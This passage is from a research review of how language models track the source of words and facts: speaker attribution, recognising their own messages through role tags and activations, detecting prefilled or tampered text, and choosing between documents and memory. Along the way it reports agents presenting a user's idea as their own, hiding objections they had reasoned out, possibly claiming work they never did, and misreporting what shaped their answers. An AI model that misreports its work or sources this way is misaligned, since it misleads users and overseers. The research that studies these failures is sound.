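If a customer says that a payment went out on Monday, an accurate summary should attribute that claim to the customer. Writing "The payment went out on Monday" presents the claim as fact. Ramnath and colleagues call this viewpoint distortion and found it in 20.8 percent of the summaries. It tended to appear near the beginning, where the human had explained the reason for a request and the summary presented the explanation as true. The category also includes summaries that present it as fact that the assistant looked something up, when the assistant had only said it was doing so.

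This resembles source amnesia, but the model may be able to identify who made the claim and omit the name to keep the summary short. Ramnath and colleagues accept that the omission is harmless in casual chats, but consider it a problem in records of conversations between a bank and its client. Models differ in what they classify as an error, or fail to detect it. On viewpoint distortion, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 78.0 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 56.8 percent and Llama 3.1 70B had 52.0 percent.

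FANToM, a related test, has questions about the facts of a conversation and about what each participant knows or believes. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 9B on it with perfect speaker labels. The model answered 85.1 percent of the factual questions correctly, and 65.7 percent of those about knowledge and beliefs. Both kinds of question require knowing who said what, but the second also requires working out what each participant could have known, so a model can attribute every line correctly and still be wrong about what a speaker believes.

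### Swapping the lines between speakers

The closest existing test of the three views comes from SpeakerBind. Xu and colleagues replaced speakers' names with special tokens computed from recordings of their voices. Qwen3.5 9B scored 70.4 percent with these tokens, almost as well as with written names. The researchers then reassigned the relevant turns to other speakers and scored the model against the original answers. A model that fully followed the new assignment would score zero, and Qwen scored 2.95 percent.

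Qwen clearly relied on the speaker tokens, but the benchmark assigns its facts arbitrarily, so plausibility offered no clue to who said what. An interest in pottery, for example, suits one user as well as another. Qwen could also have abandoned the old answer without finding the new one. When the researchers made the same change to questions about real meetings, 66.8 percent of the answers still matched the originals, down from 83.7 percent. Evidently, many of those questions either don't depend on who was speaking or reveal the answer in their wording.

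A better experiment would be a written version of the voice-swapped clips. Researchers would take a labelled conversation between a doctor and a lawyer and make a copy with some of their lines swapped, so that the lawyer describes the side effects of a drug. They would ask the model who said each swapped line and count a success only when it is right in both versions. They would need to remove giveaways such as "Thank you, doctor" from the replies. They should also include lines that either person could have said, to measure how often the model simply misreads a label.

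Current models should receive these transcripts directly, with the exact text logged, so that no other software can interfere. If they attribute 99 percent of the lines correctly in both versions, plausibility has little influence when labels are present, and errors in products are more likely to come from missing or false labels. If accuracy falls to 90 percent on the swapped lines, plausibility is overriding the labels. With 1,000 lines in each version, even a drop from 99 to 97 percent would be detectable, at about three times the standard error.

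When an open model credits the doctor with the lawyer's line, researchers could also check whether its activations still link the line to the lawyer, and whether strengthening that link corrects the answer. The transcripts should run to hundreds of lines, because a strong model will probably make too few mistakes to study in a single page.

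## Whether models can tell their own words from other people's

To withdraw a mistake or check whether the user has approved a plan, a model in a chat has to identify which earlier words were its own. For this kind of reality monitoring, it can use the role tags, whether the text sounds like something it would write, and perhaps information in its activations about what it was going to say.

### Supplied words and invented words

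Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models a task that psychologists use with people. The model either receives a pair of words and copies the second, or receives one word and a blank and fills the blank with a word of its own. It then says whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and the others were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. All six are much weaker than today's best models.

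In the first experiment, the question about the source came in the same message as the pair or two turns later. Every model identified its own words 100 percent of the time, but this is less impressive because the blank was still nearby in the prompt and most of the models leaned towards answering "internal". Overall, they did worse on supplied words. Gemma 3 12B got 47.9 percent of these right when the task took several turns, while Llama 3.3 70B got 100 percent.

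Some of the errors happened because a model failed to copy the supplied word. When Gemma 3 12B had to do the whole task in one reply, it wrote a different word 63 percent of the time. If it then answered "internal", the researchers counted an error, even though the word it had written was its own. Whenever it copied the word correctly in this condition, it also named the right source. But when the task took several turns, it copied about 90 percent of the words correctly and named the right source for only 53.5 percent of those, which does show a failure of source monitoring.

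The second experiment added a delay. The model worked through 10 or 20 pairs, then saw the first word of each pair again and had to say where the second had come from, which the transcript still showed. In half of the runs, it received feedback after each answer.

| After a delay | Own words right | Supplied words right | Sensitivity d′ | Bias *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 0.42 | −0.51 |
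| Feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The last two columns are not the researchers' own figures. They come from putting the average accuracies of all six models into the formulas for sensitivity and bias. If *H* is the share of supplied words that the models called external, and *F* is the share of their own words that they called external, then without feedback

d′ = z(0.763) − z(0.615) = 0.717 − 0.293 ≈ 0.42

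A negative *c* here means a bias towards answering "external". Feedback removed that bias, but overall accuracy stayed at about 57 percent, so on these averages the models became no better at telling the two sources apart.

The pooled figure of 0.42 describes none of the models, because it combines one that can do the task with several that mostly can't. When the researchers analyzed each model separately, most had a d′ close to zero without feedback, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.01 with 10 pairs and 1.62 with 20. Llama did well, since a perfect run of 10 pairs scores only about 2.8 under their method. In contrast, one version of Gemma 3 27B called all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs.

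Feedback also had opposite effects on different models. With 10 pairs, it raised Llama's d′ to 2.28 but lowered Gemma 3 12B's to −0.95, so Gemma tended to name the wrong source. A model can't be wrong so consistently without some information about the right answer. Part of Gemma's low score may be a side effect of the feedback, which gave the correct source of the previous word. With five words of each kind in random order, a model that repeated that source would be right 44 percent of the time. A d′ of −0.95 with no bias toward either answer corresponds to about 32 percent, so repetition alone would not explain the score.

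The software could have caused some of the errors. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models in Ollama with its default context length, which can be as short as a few thousand tokens. If a conversation exceeded the limit, the model would have lost the earliest pairs before the test. The limit is probably not the main cause, because Llama 3.3 70B did well in the same software and doubling the number of pairs had little effect on accuracy when there was no feedback.

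Asking the models how sure they were would not have helped find the errors. After a delay, their confidence in right and wrong answers from the same run differed by an average of 0.001 points on a six-point scale.

The models' bias towards "external" without feedback resembles the one Garrison and colleagues found in people. But the models had the opposite bias when asked immediately, so it seems unlikely that their bias and the human one have the same cause. Ranjan and colleagues compare the models with people only qualitatively because the human studies had different designs.

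### When only the role tag differs

In the word-pair task, a supplied word appears in both the user's message and the model's reply, so a model has to do more than read a role tag. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether models can read the tag. They put the same short description in an assistant message, a user message or a system message, and asked "Who wrote the message before this question?" The descriptions were neutral in style and did not use "I" or "you". The model had not necessarily written any of them, so the right answer was the role assigned in the conversation.

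Only 7 of 25 open models recognised the messages in their own role. The criterion was lenient: a model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for these messages than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B passed easily, giving "you" a probability of 77 percent for its own messages and at most 7 percent for the rest. Putting the description at the start of the conversation may have confused some models, because a user normally speaks first. When the description followed a request from the user, 5 of 17 models passed, including Gemma 4 31B, which had failed before.

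The researchers also looked for a mark in the activations that sets the model's own messages apart. For each layer, they measured the distances between the activations for the same text in the three roles and calculated

*R* = *D*(user, system) / average of *D*(assistant, user) and *D*(assistant, system)

If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and both are 10 units from the assistant version, *R* is 0.2, and the assistant version clearly stands out. A layer counted as carrying the mark if the assistant version was the odd one out in at least 80 percent of the texts.

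| | Recognises its own messages | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the mark | 7 models | 6 models |
| Does not carry it | 0 models | 12 models |

If the mark were unrelated to recognition, there would be only a 0.4 percent chance of all seven successful models falling in the top row. The twelve models without the mark may still process roles differently in other ways, because the measure detects only whether the assistant's messages differ from the user's and the system's by more than those two differ from each other.

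To test whether the mark affects the answer, the researchers edited it. They found the eight directions at each layer along which a text in the assistant role differs most from the same text in the user role. They then replaced the activation *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + (*y* − *x*)*BB*ᵀ

Here *y* is the activation for the same text in the user role, and *B* holds the eight directions. The edit replaces *x*'s values along those directions with *y*'s and leaves the rest of *x* unchanged.

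After this edit, the models almost stopped claiming their own messages, answering "you" at most 7 percent of the time in all seven configurations tested. The opposite edit made them more likely to claim a user's message, though the effect was small in some configurations and large in others. Edits along random directions had much smaller effects. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edit had not simply damaged them.

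The mark also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, one message announced that whoever wrote it would choose the secret number. The model should therefore wait for a guess if it wrote the message, and make a guess if the user did. Editing the mark changed whether the model waited or guessed.

However, a model's ability to recognise its own messages can depend on a small formatting detail. Qwen3.8's template puts an empty reasoning block in the model's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues left out the block, the probability that Qwen3.8-27B claimed its own message fell from 79 to 10 percent if it answered without reasoning. If it reasoned first, it still claimed 63 percent of its messages. A harness that removed the seemingly useless block could therefore make this model much worse at recognising its own words.

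Training seems to matter too, since Qwen3.6-27B has the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but lacks the mark. Li and colleagues suspect that the mark develops during reinforcement learning in an agent harness, where a model that confused its own records with outside text would make mistakes. They suggest comparing a model before and after such training.

### Recognising one's own writing

Text outside a conversation has no role tags, so a model can identify its own writing only from the writing itself. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, showed Llama 3.1 70B one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked whether it had written them. The model answered yes with a probability of 85 to 88 percent for its own summaries and almost never for those written by people.

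But Llama was about as confident in claiming summaries by its own base model, which had not yet had chat training. It also claimed 89 percent of the summaries it had written in the character of a librarian, but only 5 percent of those it had written as a pirate. It seems to recognise the usual style of an assistant and claim whatever matches it, as the view based on style and plausibility predicts.

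A text's predictability explains some of these judgements. Across 22 characters, Llama labelled fewer summaries as its own when it was much less certain of the next word than the character would have been (a correlation of −0.81). Predictability can't be the only cue, though, because the Declaration of Independence is very predictable to a model that has memorised it, and Llama correctly labelled well-known texts of this kind as not its own.

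It is harder for a model to tell its own writing from that of other models. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most of the models tested scored below a baseline of 90 percent when asked whether a text was theirs. A model that had written one text in ten could reach that baseline by always answering "no". When asked which of ten models had written a text, they gave answers that were close to random.

Models may still respond differently to their own writing even when they can't identify it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain five models were about the next token (their entropy) as they read answers written by themselves and by each other. Each model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clearest in those with about 70 billion.

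A model writes text to which it assigns high probability, so its own text will usually be easier for it to predict than another model's. This is a simpler explanation for the lower entropy than the model registering a source it can't report, because it doesn't require any internal label marking the text as its own.

### Words placed in the model's mouth

In prefilling, developers write part of a model's reply and have the model continue from there. The inserted words carry the assistant's role tag, so to tell them from its own, the model has to detect that it would not have written them.

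*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic study that first appeared in 2025, tested how Claude models tell their own words from other people's. The researchers showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that word, it usually said the answer was an accident.

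They then repeated the test but added a pattern of activations associated with bread while the model was reading the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 now often said that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have the same effect, nor did adding the bread pattern after the forced answer. So the model judged from both the visible text and an earlier internal state that represented what it was about to say.

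G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food and started its reply with "Haggis is". In five subjects where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability of 56 to 99 percent that somebody had prefilled its answer. Once the reply was finished, they replaced the stored activations for the question with those for "Describe haggis". The probability dropped below 1 percent in four subjects and to 16 percent in the other, although the reply was unchanged.

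The model apparently compares its reply with the plan that the question led it to form, but only when asked. G. and Lindsey also showed that this comparison doesn't use the part of the activations that tracks entropy and surprise. This helps explain why a model's reaction to unfamiliar words may disagree with what it reports about them.

Both methods can detect text that someone else inserted only if it differs from what the model would have written.

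Detection is unreliable in stronger models too. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues inserted answers that contradicted preferences the model had expressed consistently. They told the model that somebody might have tampered with its earlier messages and asked whether it had written all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of the insertions and never raised a false alarm. If half the conversations had insertions, it would be right 55 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It could probably detect more insertions if it had a lower threshold for reporting tampering.

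An earlier forum post from members of the same group, *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), found that models rarely mention tampering in ordinary conversation. Cetoli (2026) tested this on a large scale in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*. While 19 open models answered simple factual questions, software replaced every "the" in their output with a word such as "scarf" or "canoe". Fewer than 0.1 percent of the replies mentioned that a word had been switched.

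In many replies the model noted that something was odd, and in some it gave a false explanation. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "Rowboat" as if it had chosen the word itself, and Qwen2.5-14B blamed a "doormat" in its own answer on a typo by the user. Going by the labels in the conversation, Qwen2.5-14B clearly attributed its own word to the user. Qwen2.5-72B's apology is harder to call an error, because the word was in the assistant's turn and nothing told the model that anyone else could write there.

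Cetoli argues that the models registered the switch internally, since all 19 became less certain after it. The surprisal of the words that followed rose by 0.06 to 0.54 nats, which means the models gave those words a probability about 6 to 42 percent lower on average than in a normal answer. However, a stray "scarf" makes any sentence harder to continue, whoever wrote it. Showing that the models registered tampering would require a comparison with equally strange words they had produced themselves. The test also made it difficult for a model to report the switch, because any "the" it tried to write in its explanation would be replaced too.

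### When an agent adopts the user's idea

AI agents often develop users' ideas, and may spend dozens of steps on one suggestion. In Perfect and Stark's experiment, this kind of work led people to claim each other's ideas as their own.

In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added plausible but wrong advice to tasks from six benchmarks. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, nearly always did worse with the advice. In the worst case, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on command-line tasks fell from 67.4 to 36.0 percent. Following bad advice is a different failure from forgetting who gave it, so the researchers examined attribution separately.

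The researchers used a language model to find every statement in a set of software repair tasks where an agent said whose idea something was. A second check determined whether the idea matched the user's wrong advice. In both models, the share of these statements that presented the wrong idea as the agent's own was more than twice as high when the user gave the advice as when the same tasks came without it. The comparison is important because an agent may come up with the same wrong idea by itself.

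In one task, the user wrote "I think we should update the stack method". Gemini 3.5 Flash later wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself". In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the user's proposed fix as its own initial thought.

This resembles cryptomnesia, but the experiment doesn't show that the agents had lost track of the source. "I think" can introduce an idea that someone agrees with but didn't come up with. The software suggestions also began with "I think", so an agent might have copied the phrase along with the advice. The tasks without the advice can't rule this out, because they gave the agents no such phrase to copy.

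Asking the agent who first suggested the change would be more informative. If it credited the user, its earlier wording would have been harmless, but if it credited itself even though the user's message was still in the context, that would be cryptomnesia in the full sense. Researchers could also vary how long the agent works on the idea before they ask, to see whether developing an idea affects models as it does people.

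### Thoughts, statements and actions

There is little direct evidence about internal source monitoring, such as whether models can tell what they thought from what they said.

The closest result comes from XYEval's simulated customer service conversations. On average, the agent's reasoning identified the user's suggestion as wrong or against policy in 92 percent of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not tell the user about the problem in 23.0 percent of those conversations, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 30.8 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33.8 percent.

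The agent seems more likely to have decided not to argue than to have confused thought with speech and believed it had already raised the objection. When the simulated users were more insistent, the three models kept their disagreement to themselves in 14.5 to 26.2 percent of cases. Telling the models to stand up to such users reduced this to between 7.5 and 10.1 percent. That instruction should have had little effect if the models thought they had already argued back.

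Anthropic's introspection study shows that some models can distinguish a thought from text they are reading. The researchers added a word's activation pattern to the model while it read an unrelated sentence. They then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the Claude models tested could do both well above chance, though the results depended on the exact prompt. However, the researchers supplied the thought, and they didn't test whether the model could identify which of its own thoughts it had told anyone.

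Models also seem poor at noticing changes to their reasoning. Cetoli mentions studies by Cywiński and others (2025) and Napa and others (2026), who altered models' reasoning traces and then asked the models whether anyone had tampered with them. Detection rates were modest.

There is even less evidence about whether agents confuse what they planned with what they did. An agent that says it has run the tests when it only intended to may have mistaken the plan for the action, or it may have invented the claim because reports of finished work usually include one. Ramnath and colleagues found a similar error in summaries, but the model was describing someone else's conversation.

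A simple experiment could measure how often an agent confuses what it thought with what it said, and what it planned with what it did. The agent would note ten facts in its reasoning and tell the user five of them, and it would plan ten actions and carry out five. Researchers would later ask which facts it had told the user and which actions it had completed, once with the reasoning trace still in the context and once without it. If the agent claimed more often to have shared untold facts when the trace was present, it would be confusing thought with speech. If it made this mistake equally often without the trace, it would more likely be guessing.

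### What would separate the three views

Style best explains how models identify their own writing when there are no tags, since they have little else to use. It can't fully explain how they do so inside a conversation, because the seven models that recognised their own messages did so with neutral text that was identical in every role. This need not contradict the finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that the role a model perceives depends more on style than on tags, since a model may use the tag when the style is neutral but go by the style when the two conflict.

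Six models carried the mark but didn't recognise their messages, which is good evidence that a model can register a source without reporting it. But twice as many models lacked the mark, so they may not have registered the source at all. In the models that did recognise their messages, editing the mark changed their answers, which suggests that those models report what they register.

The researchers checked the exact text that every model received, which ruled out software as the cause of most of the failures in that experiment. But Qwen's empty reasoning block shows that software can affect the results even when it leaves every role tag intact.

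To decide between the views, researchers should make style and tags conflict in a current model. They would place sentences the model wrote during a long agent task, and sentences its user wrote, in an assistant turn in one copy of the conversation and a user turn in another. Then they would ask the model who wrote each sentence. The table gives the share of sentences the model would claim as its own if it relied on only one cue.

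| Style of the sentence | Turn it appears in | Claimed if the model follows tags | Claimed if it follows style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's | Assistant | 100% | 100% |
| User's | Assistant | 100% | 0% |
| Model's | User | 0% | 100% |
| User's | User | 0% | 0% |

If an open model's answers follow style, the researchers could check its activations, as with the swapped lines of the doctor and the lawyer, to see whether the mark follows style too.

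The researchers should also run the same conversations through a commercial agent's harness. Errors that appear only there would come from the harness. Some of the sentences should be approvals, such as "Yes, go ahead and delete it", placed in the assistant's own turn. If the agent then deleted the file, that would show it can make the mistake Claude Code's users reported even when every label is correct.

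## Whether models can tell what they read from what they learned in training

When a model answers a factual question with a document in its context, it can draw on the document or on what it learned in training. Facts from training carry no label that would help it tell the two sources apart. Most researchers have studied which source models follow when the two disagree. Only a few have asked models which source they used, and the models' answers are often wrong.

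### Making the two sources disagree

The standard experiment has three steps. Researchers ask a question without a document to find out which answer the model learned in training. They ask it again with a document that gives a different answer. Then they check whether the second reply matches the model's original answer, the document's answer, or neither.

One question in *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) asks which caucus the US representatives Greene and Gosar tried to form in April 2021. The right answer is the America First Caucus, but a news-style passage written for the test calls it the Freedom First Caucus. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the right name when prompted to go with the answer it believed, but the false name when prompted to check the passage and then answer from it.

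If *o* replies keep the original answer, *d* give the document's answer and *n* give neither, there are two common ways to report the result:

share following the document = *d* / (*o* + *d* + *n*)

memorisation ratio = *o* / (*o* + *d*)

If 30 replies give the memorised answer, 50 give the document's answer and 20 give neither, then 50 percent of replies follow the document. The memorisation ratio leaves out the 20 replies that give neither answer, so it is 30 out of 80, or 37.5 percent, which seems to imply that 62.5 percent follow the document.

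Early models often gave the answer they had memorised even when a passage contradicted it. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the name that answered the question in a passage with another name, and their models ignored the change about 47 percent of the time. Larger models did so more often. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, gave models fluent passages written to support a false answer, and the models accepted about 96 percent of them. *ClashEval* (2024) included cases where the model had been right and the document was wrong. Claude Opus took the document's answer in 31 percent of these cases and GPT-4o in 61 percent.

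*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference between the first two results to how coherent the passages were. If only one name in a passage changes, the other details still fit the original answer, so the passage looks wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it directly, and the two teams also used different models.

### What current models do

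Jeripity Venkata put 450 questions to five recent models, mostly about films, books and people. In place of a document, the models read one sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer, such as a false name for a film's director. In one condition, the sentence came before the question. In the other, the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. The table gives the share of replies that gave the sentence's answer. Facts count as obscure or famous depending on how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

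| Model | Sentence alone | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, famous facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

Some of this deference is reasonable, since the models got only 40 to 62 percent of the questions right without help. But ignorance doesn't explain most of it. When the user reminded the model of its earlier answer in a single message, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98.2 percent of the questions it had answered correctly, and Claude on 93.2 percent.

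GPT-5.5 followed the sentence less often when its own answer appeared in an earlier assistant turn (84.0 percent) than when the user reported that answer (98.2 percent). Perhaps models give more weight to text that carries their own role tag. However, only the version with the earlier assistant turn included a statement that a new source disagreed, which may have made the model less likely to follow the sentence.

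Lai and Huang used longer passages and a different prompt, and found that models deferred to the passage less. They wrote true and false passages for 3,629 questions about news events. They told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, but to give the answer they believed if the two conflicted. For events before the models' training ended, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer 42.7 percent of the time, o4-mini 33.9 percent, and three other models 80 to 82 percent. For events after training ended, which the models knew almost nothing about, all five gave the false answer 80 to 94 percent of the time.

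Small open models don't always follow what they read either. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026), a false passage with no special instruction changed the answers of a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model on only 42 to 54 percent of nearly 5,900 questions. How often models follow a document depends on the questions, the passages and the prompt at least as much as on the model, so a single figure would mean little.

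### What shifts the balance

Models resist a document more when they know the fact well, as the table shows for every model except Gemini, where the difference is tiny. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, reports that a fact's popularity predicted resistance less well than whether the fact changes over time or is in dispute. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect from how often people edited a subject's Wikidata entry, but most questions in that test were about facts that don't change.

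Models also follow a document less often when what it says is implausible. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed dates in passages that a model had just used to answer a question. Qwen2.5 7B kept the original date 4.6 percent of the time when the new one was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2 percent when it was 18 to 40 years off, and 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off.

The amount of text seems to matter less than one might expect. Abbas and colleagues found no significant difference between supplying one passage and ten. In older systems, trained specifically to answer from retrieved text, supplying many passages nearly eliminated the use of memory. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, measured memorisation ratios below 3.6 percent on one set of questions and 8.5 percent on another.

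The evidence on position comes mainly from tests in which two documents conflict. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory tables about fictional people and places, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The models tended to favour an option because of its position, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders to cancel this out. With order balanced, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference.

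The source given for a claim also affects whether a model accepts it over what it learned in training. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took exam questions that four commercial models had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong option was right. The models adopted the wrong option more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user, and least often when it came from an unnamed third party. Results from a lookup tool were especially persuasive. This fits the earlier finding that Llama 3.3 70B rejected a false sum far more often when it came from a user than from a tool.

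Models also differ in how readily they change their answers. When half of the suggested answers were right and half were wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of suggestions from the user and 27 percent of those from credible sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 percent, respectively.

Even one phrase can determine whether a small model follows what it reads or what it learned in training. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, told Qwen2.5 7B that an object had the wrong colour, for example that grass is purple. The model followed the claim 90 percent of the time when the text included the word "definitely", and 14 percent when the text called the claim an unverified rumour.

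The instruction has the largest effect of all. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models to use only the document, they gave the document's answer nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, the three commercial models gave the document's answer 6 to 12 percent of the time, Llama 51 percent and DeepSeek 71 percent. These results exclude replies that gave neither the document's answer nor the one learned in training, which were common. Counting all replies, DeepSeek's share was 63 percent.

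Telling models to check a passage can make them give more false answers. Lai and Huang's "verify" prompt told models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then to answer from it or decline. With this prompt, GPT-5.1's rate of false answers on older events rose from 42.7 to 74.8 percent, and o4-mini's from 33.9 to 87.0 percent. The models also declined more often when the passage was true, which cut GPT-5.1's accuracy on those passages from 92.3 to 62.5 percent. The prompt mentioned no evidence other than the passage itself, and a false passage can be coherent.

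The verify prompt led GPT-5.1 to replace 552 correct answers with the planted ones. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to what the model had learned in training restored 546 of the correct answers. A model that follows a document may therefore still retain what it learned in training and be able to distinguish it from what it read.

### Asking models which source they used

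A model can identify the more reliable source but give that reliability little weight in its choices. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters could identify which of two sources had the better track record 99 to 100 percent of the time, but swapping the track records changed their choices by at most 4 percentage points. A source can also change a model's answer without the response mentioning that influence.

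Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured how often models correctly report whether supplied information influenced their answers. They asked 1,708 questions and added a user's suggestion that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The model had to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge alone.

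To test whether the suggestion had influenced the model's answer, the researchers removed it and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but now gave it at most once. They counted the suggestion as not influential if the model had originally rejected it or now gave the suggested answer at least three times. They excluded the cases in between.

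Across eleven commercial models, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.66. The table shows five of these models. The last column was calculated for this report by putting the researchers' rounded rates into the formula for sensitivity, so its values are approximate.

| Model | Credits the suggestion when it mattered | Credits it when it did not | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
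| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 | 0.2 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5 mini have almost the same balanced accuracy but make different errors. GPT-5 mini usually credits the user, whether or not the user's suggestion mattered. Opus 5.5 nearly always attributes its answers to its own knowledge, though it credits the user several times as often when the suggestion mattered as when it did not. With the same sensitivity and no bias, Opus 5.5 would score about 65 percent. That is still poor, but it suggests that some of its failures to credit the user come from a bias against doing so rather than a complete inability to tell whether the suggestion mattered.

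Whether a model credits a source also depends on the kind of source. When the system prompt contained an answer key, Gemini 3.1 Pro credited the key in 92 percent of the cases where it affected the answer and in none of the others. It credited suggestions from users in only 8 percent of the cases where they affected the answer. When the system prompt contained a neutral note, the model almost always reported relying on it, including in 96 percent of the cases where the note had made no difference.

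Zhou and colleagues tested retrieved passages only on small open models. When passages argued for wrong answers to science questions, Qwen3 8B had a balanced accuracy of 0.66 and tended to credit the passage even when it had not affected the answer. So a model may understate the influence of a user's suggestion but overstate that of a document. The commercial models' results for suggestions may not hold for documents.

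Models' reports of their sources look much more accurate when the task is very simple. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models one-sentence documents and questions such as "What is the capital of France?", then asked whether each answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge. The answer and the report both matched what the researchers expected in 92 to 100 percent of runs, except in one condition, where the smallest model often refused to answer. For example, models answered "Tokyo" and reported using the document when it named Tokyo as the capital, and answered "Paris" and reported using their own knowledge when it was about snow.

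These reports are correct, but a model could produce them by checking whether the answer appears in the document. This check fails when the document gives the same answer the model learned in training.

### When the document and the memory agree

Suppose a document correctly names Paris as the capital of France, and a model answers "Paris". The answer would be the same whether it came from the document or from training. In this case, Afendulev and colleagues' models reported using the document. The researchers expected this because the prompt told the models to prefer a relevant document, but nobody knows whether the reports were true.

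Researchers can change the document and ask again, but different changes test different things. If they remove the document, the model will still answer "Paris", so the document had no influence by Zhou and colleagues' definition. If they change "Paris" to "Tokyo" in the document, the model may well answer "Tokyo", which suggests that it had been reading the document. These conclusions can both be correct, because the model may have used the document even though it didn't need it.

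Abbas and colleagues used the second method on a large scale. They chose answers containing a value, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They then replaced that value throughout the passages and asked again. They counted an answer with the new value as coming from the passages and one with the old value as coming from memory. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2 percent in the smallest model to 13.3 percent in the largest, which has about 15 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 15.7 percent. An earlier version of the test left the old value in the passages' titles and produced figures about twice as high.

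But the edit creates a conflict that was not there before, and the model may respond to the conflict. In Qwen2.5 7B, the share of answers attributed to memory more than tripled when the new date was 150 years off instead of 3. The size of the edit shouldn't matter if the test only revealed where the first answer came from. Some of those answers probably came from the passage at first, and the model turned to its memory only once the passage looked wrong. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the passage's value, but also stated the value it remembered and said the source seemed to be mistaken.

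The two comparisons below can show that memory contributes to answers on average, but they can't identify the source of a single answer. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs documents about real subjects with documents about invented ones, keeping the structure and questions the same, so a difference in accuracy should come from familiarity with the subject. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports a related effect in answers about earlier research. Replacing a closely related paper in the context reduced hedging by 47 points if the model didn't remember the paper but by only 14 if it did, so a remembered paper kept affecting answers after it was removed.

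The three views of misattribution make different predictions about the case where both sources agree. If models judge by plausibility, they should credit whichever source would normally supply such a fact, so they should credit training for the capital of France and a document for last quarter's sales. If they register the source but don't report it, their activations should differ between reading and remembering even when their reports don't. As with the earlier probes, though, we have no independent label to check this against. If the software causes the errors, models should report the source correctly while the document is in the context and make mistakes once the harness removes or summarises it.

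Afendulev and colleagues have evidence against a simple version of the first view. After a model had answered "Paris", they replaced the document but kept the model's stored activations for the question and answer. The model's report of its source never changed, even though the model could repeat the new document. They then copied in the stored activations from another run with the same question and answer but a different document. The report now always matched the other run, although the visible text had not changed. The models were therefore not working out the source from the visible text alone.

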